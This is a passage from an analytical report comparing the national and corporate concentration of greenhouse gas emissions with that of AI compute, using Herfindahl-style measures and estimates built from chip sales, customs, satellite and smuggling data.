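| India | 4.4 | 8% | 8.3% | 8% |
| EU | 3.2 | 6% | 5.8% | 6% |
| Russia | 2.6 | 5% | about 5% | 5% |
| G20 without the African Union | about 41 | 77% | 76% | 80% |

Indonesia is sixth, and the six together produced 62% of emissions in 2025. Revisions to the estimates can change these numbers more than a year's real change in emissions does. China's 29.5% share of EDGAR's 54.1 billion tonnes for 2025 is about 16.0 billion tonnes, 0.4 billion more than UNEP's 2024 figure. But in EDGAR's data China's emissions rose only 0.1% in 2025, so almost all of the increase comes from new estimates of earlier years.

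G20 members account for 80.0% of fossil CO2 emissions, but not all of the largest emitters are members. Iran, a non-member, released 829 million tonnes in 2024, more than Indonesia, Saudi Arabia or Brazil. Viet Nam, also a non-member, released more than twice as much as Argentina, a member. Replacing Argentina with Iran would raise the G20's share to 81.6%. Another 3.3% comes from international flights and shipping, which are not counted in any country's total.

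Leaving out land use also omits nearly all of some countries' emissions. The Democratic Republic of the Congo emitted 6 million tonnes of fossil CO2 in 2024, 0.02% of the world total, yet it is among the countries losing the most tropical forest.

### How the list changes on other bases

The Global Carbon Project's estimates of fossil CO2 emissions from consumption in the early 2020s lower China's total by roughly a tenth, India's by around 7% and Russia's by around 15%. They raise the American total by about a tenth and the EU's by about a quarter. The middle column is approximate because it applies these rounded adjustments to the 2024 figures.

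The last column shows total CO2 emissions since 1850, including those from land use. The figures come mainly from Simon Evans's 2021 Carbon Brief analysis, with later estimates for the EU's 27 current members.

| Emitter | Fossil CO2 by territory, 2024 | Fossil CO2 by consumption | All CO2 since 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 33% | about 30% | 11% |
| United States | 12% | about 13% | 20% |
| India | 8% | about 7% | 3% |
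| EU | 6% | about 8% | 12% |
| Russia | 5% | about 4% | 7% |

Consumption accounting barely changes the list of largest emitters. China stays far ahead, and the EU draws level with India at around 3 billion tonnes. Those two are too close to rank because trade estimates are much less precise than fuel records.

Cumulative accounting changes the ranking much more. The United States moves to first place with nearly twice China's share, and India falls from third to seventh among individual countries. Evans's ten largest cumulative emitters were the United States, China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Germany, India, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Brazil and Indonesia rank so high because deforestation caused more than 80% of their historical emissions. Both would rank much lower if only fossil fuel emissions were counted.

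All ten are in the G20, so for the largest emitters the choice of basis matters more for how much each might owe than for whether it belongs in the group. The United Kingdom, for instance, produces 0.7% of today's fossil CO2 but has released about 3% of the CO2 emitted since 1850.

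## Estimating national compute from public evidence

No government publishes a count of the AI compute on its territory, as states do for greenhouse gas emissions in the inventories they send to the UNFCCC. Outsiders have to estimate it from other evidence, such as chipmakers' reported revenue, customs records of imports, and satellite images of the cooling equipment at large data centres.

Epoch AI has produced most of the public estimates. They are easy to compare because they use the same unit, but two of them may agree because they share data.

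### Chip sales

A few companies design nearly all AI chips. Most of them report revenue every quarter but not the number of chips sold, so analysts divide:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price

Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's reported revenue from data-centre computing and subtracts an assumed 1 to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's revenue by a price range taken from news reports and analysts to estimate how many were sold.

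Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the first widely sold Blackwell model implies sales of 262,000 to 333,000 chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the total is roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100e. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the price, because large customers negotiate discounts and some orders include whole servers as well as chips.

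Analysts can check the method against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gave estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell. When the chips are converted to H100e, the errors partly cancel, and the model's total of 10.7 million is 7% below the 11.5 million that Huang's figures imply. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI raised some of its Hopper price estimates to fit his statement.

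The evidence for other suppliers is weaker. Google designs its TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, but does not publish how many. Epoch AI uses press reports and Broadcom's comments to investors to estimate what Google pays, then divides by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's likely margin. Amazon has disclosed how many of its Trainium2 chips it has deployed. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts.

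An error in estimating Huawei's output would barely change the world total but could noticeably change China's share. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia supplies about 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Yeh 2026, *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience*), so Huawei's output is at most about 2.4% of the total. If its output were twice that, China's share of new compute would rise from around 10% to around 12%.

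Epoch AI's first database of chip sales, published in January 2026, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The AI Index published a figure of 17.1 million in April. These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about an eighth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

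### Who bought the chips

Epoch AI also divides the chips among their buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists separate figures for the largest American cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

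Epoch AI acknowledges that the data misses some owners and is less complete before 2023, when it did not yet track Google's TPUs. The early gap matters little because chips from those years are now a small part of the stock. The missing owners are a bigger problem, since many are outside the United States and buy through resellers or local cloud companies.

The 71% includes chips that the five companies keep in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and it leaves out other American owners, so it is not a national share. Adding xAI, which had roughly 3% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, brings the American share by ownership to at least 74%. CoreWeave and the smaller cloud companies would raise it further. These figures count compute by owner, so analysts need records of where the chips went to estimate how much is on American soil.

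### Customs records

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged with their memory in Taiwan, which gives analysts a common starting point for tracing them, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, is the source of the 72% share for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, because customs records miss chips that China makes and uses at home.

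The American share has risen over time, according to Banyan Hill's account of the same data.

| Period | US share of new AI compute |
|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 (each year) | 60–63% |
| 2025 | about 72% |
| January to June 2026 | 78% |

何 also reports the 78%, but both accounts draw on the same Epoch AI release. A better test is whether the yearly shares add up to Epoch AI's own cumulative figure. If deliveries grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, as Epoch AI finds they have since 2024, about 25% of all the compute delivered by mid-2026 arrived before 2025, 38% during 2025 and 37% in the first half of 2026. The weighted average is then

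(0.25 × 61.5%) + (0.38 × 72%) + (0.37 × 78%) ≈ 72%

The yearly shares are therefore consistent with the total. They also imply that the cumulative US share is rising above 72%. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute for another year, its cumulative share would reach about 76% by mid-2027.

Customs records are hard to use because officials classify goods by tariff code, not by chip model. Most countries share codes only to six digits, and a six-digit code can cover both AI servers and ordinary office equipment. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists de Soyres, Haag and colleagues tried to separate AI hardware from the other goods under these codes.

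US imports recorded under the detailed code for graphics processors are far lower than TSMC's production of Nvidia chips would suggest, probably because the chips arrive inside graphics cards and servers, which have other codes. The same thing happens with chips of every kind. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the think tank AEI, estimates that the United States must import, on net, about 15% of the world's chips, but official figures for 2023 put its share of world chip imports at 3%.

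Two governments can also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under three codes covering servers, server boards and parts. American officials put most of it under the server code, while Taiwanese officials put more under the other two. Counting only the server code therefore gives a much larger figure from American records than from Taiwanese ones.

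De Soyres and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the three codes together. By that measure, the world traded more than $272 billion of AI-related goods in the first half of 2025, 65% more than a year earlier. But the total includes graphics cards for gamers and parts for ordinary computers, and it excludes AI hardware classified under other codes.

Analysts also have to convert dollars into compute, and the price per unit of compute varies widely by chip. Epoch AI's middle price for an H20 in 2024 was about $12,000, and an H20 provides only about 0.15 H100e, so buyers paid around $80,000 per H100e. A B200 at $37,000 works out at about $15,000 per H100e. An analyst who converted both countries' imports at the B200 rate would overestimate the compute from China's H20 purchases by a factor of more than five.

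Goods that pass through a third country also make national compute harder to estimate. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Mexico sold the United States more than $60.4 billion of servers for AI data centres in the first half of 2026. Most of this business is assembly for Taiwanese manufacturers.

Suppose $100 million of H100s go from Taiwan to Mexico, where a factory builds them into servers and sends them to Texas. A complete H100 server costs about 38% more than its chips, according to one cost breakdown that Epoch AI cites, so American officials would record about $138 million of imports. Adding up every country's imports would count the same chips twice. Subtracting Mexico's exports from its imports would leave it with minus $38 million of hardware. Analysts have to identify the chips inside the servers and credit them only to their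 final destination.

Hong Kong creates the same problem on a larger scale. UN trade data treats it as separate from mainland China, so a chip that a Hong Kong dealer sends to Shenzhen counts as an export, even though it stays in the same country.

### Catalogues of clusters

Researchers can instead list individual clusters from company announcements, news reports and official documents, then add them up by country. Pilz and colleagues built the best-known catalogue, which Epoch AI publishes. According to Epoch AI, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the catalogue in May 2025 and China had 15%.

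Those shares are close to the customs estimates, but the catalogue covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Its national shares are accurate only if it covers the same proportion of each country's compute, which is unlikely. American companies advertise their largest clusters to investors and customers, while Chinese companies have reason to keep quiet about theirs. De Soyres and colleagues treat the catalogue's Chinese total as a minimum.

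If the catalogue covered Chinese compute only half as completely as everyone else's, China's true share would be 26% and the American share would fall to 65%. The customs estimates make a correction this large unlikely, but the catalogue cannot rule it out.

The catalogue is more useful for single sites, if readers check that those sites exist. In 2025 the hosting company TRG Datacenters published a ranking that gave the United States 39.7 million H100e, more than twice the world's stock at the end of that year. The catalogue lists planned sites alongside working ones, which could explain such a number.

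| Country | TRG ranking (million H100e) | Largest planned sites in the catalogue (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The match is too close to be a coincidence, so the ranking almost certainly included unbuilt data centres. More than half of the American total comes from one campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering for 2030, which is marked as unlikely in the catalogue. Nearly all of South Korea's total comes from one proposed 3-gigawatt site. The computing power listed for projects like these is a guess based on their planned electricity supply and completion date.

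Adding up the rows also counts some chips twice, because the catalogue gives each phase of a project its own row and a later phase can include the chips from earlier ones. For example, the second phase of the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, has 300,000 chips, including 100,000 from the first phase.

The ranking gave China only 400,000 H100e, less than a fifth of France's total, largely because the catalogue has little information on planned Chinese sites. It put China behind India and made the United Arab Emirates a compute power because of plans for 2030. The ranking would have badly misled governments deciding whom to invite to a club.

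### Satellite images and power

Satellite images let outsiders check a site without relying on its owner's announcements. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much computing it can support. The researchers bought high-resolution images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units on and around each building, and estimated how much heat the units could remove. They left out one of the campus's three zones because its buildings had far too little cooling for AI servers. The four remaining buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

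The images also showed signs that the buildings were in use. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fan blades had left coloured smears, which happens when they move between exposures. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts their combined power at 170 megawatts.

Satellites can't photograph the chips inside, so the last step uses sales estimates. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. If each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e, Horinger has around 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% as much as Colossus 2 has.

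The estimate depends on the type of chip as much as on the amount of power. In Epoch AI's catalogue, a cluster of B200s needs about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 170 megawatts could run around 85,000 of them. That would be more than 200,000 H100e, over twice the estimate for Horinger. The researchers had good grounds for assuming that Huawei uses its own chips, but the same method would be much less reliable for a data centre whose owner could have bought from several suppliers.

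The estimate fits what analysts know about Huawei's production. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have received around 11% of them. That is plausible for one of the company's main sites, but this is a weak check because the researchers used the same sales data to work out which chips were there.

Estimating a whole country's compute is much harder than estimating one campus's. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China has about 1.8 million H100e on its own territory, 22 times as much as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Either most of China's compute is spread over many smaller buildings, or the national estimates are too high. Satellite analysts would have to examine hundreds of buildings to find out which is true, and an ordinary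 office block can hold several thousand chips without attracting attention.

### Smuggled chips

Export controls have encouraged smugglers to bring advanced chips into China, and those chips do not appear in China's legal imports. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many arrived.

One starts with indictments and news investigations of chips that left legitimate supply chains. The allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Some may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the researchers reduced that number. They then increased it to account for cases that nobody had discovered:

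smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Their middle assumption was that authorities and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled compute, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They considered anything from 10% to 80% possible, and that range alone changes the estimate eightfold. The median estimate from this method is about 530,000 H100e.

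The other method uses reporters' interviews with people in China who sell restricted chips. The researchers multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the volume each one handles, then allowed for chips that buyers import directly. That gives a median of about 700,000 H100e. The range is wider because both the number of sellers and their volumes are uncertain.

Epoch AI ran thousands of simulations with random values for each assumption and combined the two estimates. The combined median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's own range because an error in one may offset an error in the other, provided the errors are independent. But both estimates depend partly on the same news reports and may count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

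Other researchers have reached similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 169,000 for that year. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is 47% higher but includes only 23% more chips, mostly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips are recent models. The three estimates are not independent, since Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's method and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure.

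Trade records offer a separate check on smuggling estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest alleged smuggling case, servers worth $2.5 billion contained about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e, around a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some of the difference may come from legal trade, because importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they are going next. If a Malaysian-made server were sold through Singapore, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore.

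According to Epoch AI, the 300,000 H100e allegedly smuggled into China equal about a quarter of the compute that China made itself or bought legally, which implies that the latter is around 1.2 million H100e. The table adds the two amounts and compares the sum with the AI Index's world stock of 17.1 million.

| Smuggled compute (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world |
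|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 0% | 7% |
| 290,000 (low) | 1.5 million | 19% | 9% |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 35% | 11% |
| 1.6 million (high) | 2.8 million | 57% | 16% |

The world total is the same in every row because chipmakers' sales already include the smuggled chips. A customs estimate that misses the final shipment into China counts them in the last country recorded, probably in Southeast Asia. Correcting the estimate would move them to China's total and so increase the combined share of the United States and China.

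Market surveys inside China are a poor guide to the country's computing power when they don't break down shipments by chip model. The research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. The Nvidia chips would provide about 100,000 H100e if all were H20s, and 1.7 million if all were B200s or B300s. The actual total is somewhere in between.

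### Compute rented abroad

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. These are the hardest part of China's compute to measure, because the chips never enter the country and satellite images can't show whose software they run.

ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China includes about 1 million abroad, more than a third. Counting these rented chips would raise China's share of the AI Index's world stock from about 11% to about 16%. Using Epoch AI's upper limit for smuggling instead of its median estimate would raise the share by the same amount.

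ChinaTalk reached its total in two independent ways. One author added up the chips that China bought, made, smuggled or could use remotely, and another worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. The results were nearly the same, but ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the number is within a factor of ten and would be surprised if it were much more precise. The agreement makes a total of 20 million very unlikely, but two rough estimates can match by luck, so it does little to distinguish 2 million from 4 million.

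### Training compute by developer

Chip ownership and location don't show how much compute goes into frontier models. Microsoft's share of the 71%, for example, includes chips that OpenAI rents, but also chips that run office software or serve thousands of unrelated customers.

Frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, even on generous assumptions. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 6.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 41% of the 16 million in operation, if Google DeepMind is at the top of Epoch AI's range. Including Meta's AI researchers would raise that share, but the share left for training after serving users is considerably smaller.

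Google and Meta use some of the rest to rank search results, posts and advertisements. Banks, drug companies and smaller AI developers rent capacity from cloud companies. Other chips are in warehouses or half-finished buildings. If chips started running an average of four months after sale, as Cottier and Bye assume for Huawei's, and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about a quarter of all chips ever sold would not yet be running.

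Analysts can estimate the compute behind a particular model from its hardware:

training FLOP = chips × running time × rated speed × share of that speed achieved

Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours of H100 time. At the chips' full rated speed, that would be about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The rule of thumb based on weights and tokens gives 3.6 × 10^25, so the chips ran at about a third of that speed. This check is possible because Meta published both sets of numbers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose either for their leading models, and analysts sometimes infer the compute from a model's test scores. An estimate made that way can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores.

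The United States seems to have a larger lead over China in training compute than in compute overall. *United States vs China*, a market newsletter (Heffernan, 2026), reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put the US advantage in training compute at roughly 16 to 1. The ratio for all compute delivered since 2022 is about 7 to 1. The training ratio is only a rough indication, because the newsletter reports it secondhand and does not explain it in detail.

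A model may also have been trained outside its developer's home country. Heffernan reports accusations that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained a model partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

Training compute can also understate a developer's capabilities, because a developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and acquire some of that model's abilities with far fewer FLOP. The Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American developers about 13 months ahead, and that distillation by Chinese laboratories cuts the lead roughly in half.

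## Calculating how concentrated each one is

Economists have several ways to turn a list of shares into a single measure of concentration. Emissions and compute look almost equally concentrated by one of these measures and very different by others.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the top-n share, which adds up the n largest shares. According to EDGAR figures reported by Argus Media, China and the United States emitted 40.6% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025. Dividing UNEP's 2024 tonnages by its headline total, which includes land use, would give 37%. The same two countries received about 82% of the AI compute delivered since 2022. A top-n share does not show how the leaders divide their total, so two countries with 41% each have the same top-two share as one with 72% and one with 10%.

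Another measure is how many countries, starting with the largest, it takes to reach 80% of the world total. It takes two for compute and sixteen for fossil CO2, which EDGAR lists for every country, if the EU counts as one emitter. Small errors can change these counts. The fifteen largest emitters produce 79.94% of fossil CO2, so the sixteenth, Viet Nam, is needed only to cover a gap of 24 million tonnes, about what Jordan emits in a year. If China had 7% of the world's compute instead of 10%, the top two countries would have 79% and the count would rise to at least three.

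A third measure uses every country's share, not only the largest ones:

sum of squared shares = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + ...

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each country's share. It equals 1 if one country has everything and 1/N if N countries have equal shares. Squaring gives large shares much more weight. A country with 30% adds 0.09 to the index, and a country with 3% adds 0.0009.

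The index is easier to interpret as an effective number of holders:

effective number = 1 ÷ sum of squared shares

Four countries with 25% each have an index of 0.25, so the effective number is four. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, so that a few tiny parties don't make a two-party system look fragmented.

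In the example with an effective number of 1.9, the largest holder is seven times the size of the next, although the figure can suggest two evenly matched rivals. Small countries also have almost no effect on the result. *'We're only 1% of emissions'*, by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British research group, identified 27 countries where newspapers had used a small national share to argue for slower cuts. Each emits around 1% of the world's CO2, but together they emit more than 21%, which is more than the United States and India combined. Twenty-seven equal shares totaling 21% would add less than 0.002 to the index.

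The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, is misleading here. It is 0 if every country has the same amount and close to 1 if one country has everything. If k countries out of N share everything equally and the rest have nothing,

Gini = 1 − k/N

If two of the UN's 193 members split a total equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.99, and if ten do, it is 0.95. Both values are close to 1 because most countries have almost nothing.

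The Gini coefficient also depends on which countries the analyst includes. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power that advanced AI development needs. If two of those 32 held all the compute in equal shares, the Gini would be 0.94. That is lower than the 0.95 for ten equal emitters among 193 countries, so emissions would appear more concentrated than compute.

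### Emissions and compute compared

EDGAR's 2025 shares for the six largest emitters give most of the index for emissions.

| Emitter | Share of all gases, 2025 | Squared share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 29.5% | 0.0870 |
| United States | 11.1% | 0.0123 |
| India | 8.3% | 0.0069 |
| EU | 5.8% | 0.0034 |
| Russia | 4.8% | 0.0023 |
| Indonesia | 2.5% | 0.0006 |
| Total | 62.0% | 0.1125 |

The published summary does not give the shares of the countries that emit the other 38%, so the index can only be calculated as a range. If a very large number of tiny emitters produced the 38%, they would add almost nothing, which gives a lower bound of 0.1125. None of these countries emits more than Indonesia, whose share is 2.5%, so each one's squared share is at most 0.025 times its share. Together they add at most 0.38 × 0.025, or 0.0095, which gives an upper bound of 0.122. This range is equivalent to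 8.2 to 8.9 effective emitters.

For compute, the American share contributes 0.72², or 0.518, to the index, and the Chinese share contributes 0.10², or 0.01. Epoch AI's headline figures don't divide the remaining 18% among countries. If none of those countries has more than China, they add at most 0.18 × 0.10, or 0.018, so the index is between 0.528 and 0.546, or 1.8 to 1.9 effective holders. Even if one country had the whole 18%, the effective number would be just under 1.8.

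Compute is therefore between four and five times as concentrated as emissions. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 0.18. The index for emissions is well below that threshold and the index for compute is about three times the threshold, though the authorities chose it to judge company mergers, not countries.

At least 94% of the compute index comes from the American share. Errors in estimating smuggling or Huawei's output mostly affect China's share, so they hardly change the effective number. A five-point error in the American share would change it much more. If the true share were 67%, the effective number would be around 2.1 or 2.2.

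### How much the counting rules matter

The next table shows the emissions figures recalculated on other bases, with ranges where data on smaller emitters is missing. The EU counts as one emitter except where stated.

| Emissions basis | Top two | Effective emitters |
|---|---|---|
| All gases, 2025 | 41% | 8.2–8.9 |
| All gases including land use, 2024 | 38% | 9.0–10.9 |
| Fossil CO2, 2024 | 45% | 7.2 |
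| Fossil CO2, 2024, EU as 27 countries | 45% | 7.3 |
| All CO2 since 1850 | 32% | 9.5–13.8 |

The second row uses estimates from *Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) by the research firm Rhodium Group, which attributes 26% of net emissions to China, 12% to the United States, 8% to India and 6% to the EU. Including land use makes emissions less concentrated because much deforestation happens outside the top four emitters.

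Splitting the EU into 27 countries barely changes the effective number of emitters, because the EU's share is only 6%. It does raise the number of emitters needed to reach 80% of fossil CO2 from sixteen to twenty-one. Germany, Italy and other individual countries replace the EU on that list, which then extends as far as Egypt.

Emissions are least concentrated when counted from 1850, because the early industrial countries have large historical totals and China's share of the total is much smaller than its share of current emissions. The United States has emitted more than China since 1850, but China has emitted more since 1990, with about 24% of all fossil CO2 compared with about 17% for the United States. The shares since 1990 are estimates that fill in the years between EDGAR's published data points.

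The equivalent table for compute needs more assumptions.

| Compute basis | United States | China | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, by rated speed | 72% | 10% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Location, by number of chips | about 66% | 18% | 2.0–2.2 |
| Owner's headquarters | 74–95% | 5% | 1.1–1.8 |
| Chinese rentals abroad credited to China | 72% | about 16% | 1.8 |
| Training compute, by developer | about 94% | about 6% | 1.1 |

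Counting chips instead of measuring speed gives the most even of the five distributions. The American figure in that row assumes that the proportions among everyone except China stay the same.

The range for owners is wide because the known American companies own 74%, while the nationality of many smaller owners is unclear. If all of those owners were American, the United States would have 95%. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at about 3% of the world's stock. Adding them would bring China to about 8% and barely change the effective number.

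The fourth row reassigns about a million H100e from other countries to China, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies use that much compute abroad. If all those chips were in the United States, the American share would fall to 66% and the effective number would be 2.0 to 2.2. The last row is the least reliable because it assumes that the United States and China account for all frontier training and that the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 to 1 is right.

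Including unbuilt data centres would change the result more than any of these choices. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data charts, gives nearly the same figures as the TRG ranking, which included them, and those figures imply around three effective holders. Whether a site has been built is a matter of fact, while the other choices depend on definitions.

Existing compute is more concentrated than emissions on all of these bases. The lowest figure for emissions is 7.2 effective emitters, and the highest figure for existing compute is 2.2.

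### Companies

Governments regulate compute and fuel mostly through companies, and the two also differ greatly in concentration at that level. The five largest American owners held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes about 25 percentage points of that to Google, mainly because of its TPUs.

For fossil fuels, the closest equivalent is the Carbon Majors database from InfluenceMap, a British think tank. It uses the output of the largest oil, gas, coal and cement producers to calculate their emissions, including those released when customers burn the fuel. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies accounted for just over half of fossil fuel carbon emissions that year. Saudi Aramco was the largest, at 1.79 billion tonnes (Macao News, 2026), and five state-owned companies together produced nearly a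 fifth of emissions.

| | Compute, by owner | Fossil CO2, by producer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest company | Google, about 25% | Saudi Aramco, about 4.5% |
| Five large companies | 71% | nearly 20% |
| Effective number | at most 8.7 | at least 22 |

The effective numbers are again only bounds. Compute would be least concentrated if the other four American companies split the remaining 46% equally and everyone else had tiny shares, which gives a minimum index of 0.115. For fuel, no company has more than 4.5%, so the index can't be higher than 0.045.

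One column counts producers and the other counts buyers, so they don't measure the same thing. Chip designers are the nearest counterpart to fuel producers, and Nvidia's share of about 60% means their effective number can be at most 2.8. Counting by user would add OpenAI to the list, with 10 to 15% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Governments own many of the largest fossil fuel producers, including Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom, which Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* lists among the largest after Aramco. Straight Arrow News' *More than half of global fossil fuel-related CO2 emissions* reports that the five largest investor-owned companies accounted for only about 5% of fossil CO2 in the 2023 edition of the database. The five largest compute owners are all private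 companies based in the United States. The US government can therefore regulate most of the world's AI compute through companies in its jurisdiction, but regulating the main fuel producers would require several governments to restrain companies that they own and often depend on for revenue.

Fuel production is slowly becoming more concentrated. In 2024, 32 companies were responsible for half of fossil CO2, down from 36 in 2023 and 38 five years earlier.

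### Trends in emissions

EDGAR's fossil CO2 data is complete enough to calculate the index for earlier years. The table counts the EU's current 27 members as one emitter in every year.

| Year | Largest emitter | Second | Effective emitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | United States, 22% | EU, 17% | 9.4 |
| 2005 | China, 21% | United States, 20% | 9.4 |
| 2015 | China, 30% | United States, 14% | 8.0 |
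| 2020 | China, 33% | United States, 12% | 7.1 |
| 2024 | China, 33% | United States, 12% | 7.2 |

Between 1990 and 2005 China replaced the United States as the largest emitter, but concentration stayed the same, because the index depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which countries have them. Continued growth in China's emissions then made emissions more concentrated until about 2020. Since then its emissions have grown at about the same rate as the world's.

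The trend would reverse if China's emissions fell while those of other developing countries rose. China's emissions barely rose in 2025, and Climate TRACE's preliminary estimate for June 2026 is 0.2% lower than a year earlier, but changes that small are within the margin of error. If China's emissions fell by 2% a year and everyone else's grew by 1%, China's share of global greenhouse gas emissions would fall from 29.5% to 25% in seven or eight years. The effective number would rise to about 10 or 11, still far above the figure for compute.

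### Trends and forecasts for compute

Compute is becoming more concentrated much faster than emissions are. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, which by itself lowers the upper limit on the effective number of recipients from about 2.8 in 2022–2024 to about 1.6.

China's own chipmakers are unlikely to reverse this any time soon. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed, after the United States tightened its controls on the H20. But Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory chips.

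American export policy could have a larger effect. A December 2025 editor's note in the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) cited news that the US Commerce Department would allow exports of the H200, which has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory. The world's stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If it grows 2.5-fold in a year, buyers will receive about 30 million more. A million H200s would be about 3% of that. China would need three million a year, on top of what it already gets, to raise its share of new compute from 10% to 20%.

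Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects each region's share of world compute to 2031. It starts with an earlier forecast of the world total by the AI Futures Project and lowers it to allow for shortages of chipmaking equipment. The result is about 370 gigawatts in 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. The forecast adds up existing and announced AI data centres for Europe, follows the AI Futures Project's expectations for China, and assigns the rest to the United States. The scenario's epilogue describes a second case, in which European governments try to build much more.

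| 2031 case, share of gigawatts | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere | Effective holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | just under 70% | 15% | 5% | 11% | about 2.0 |
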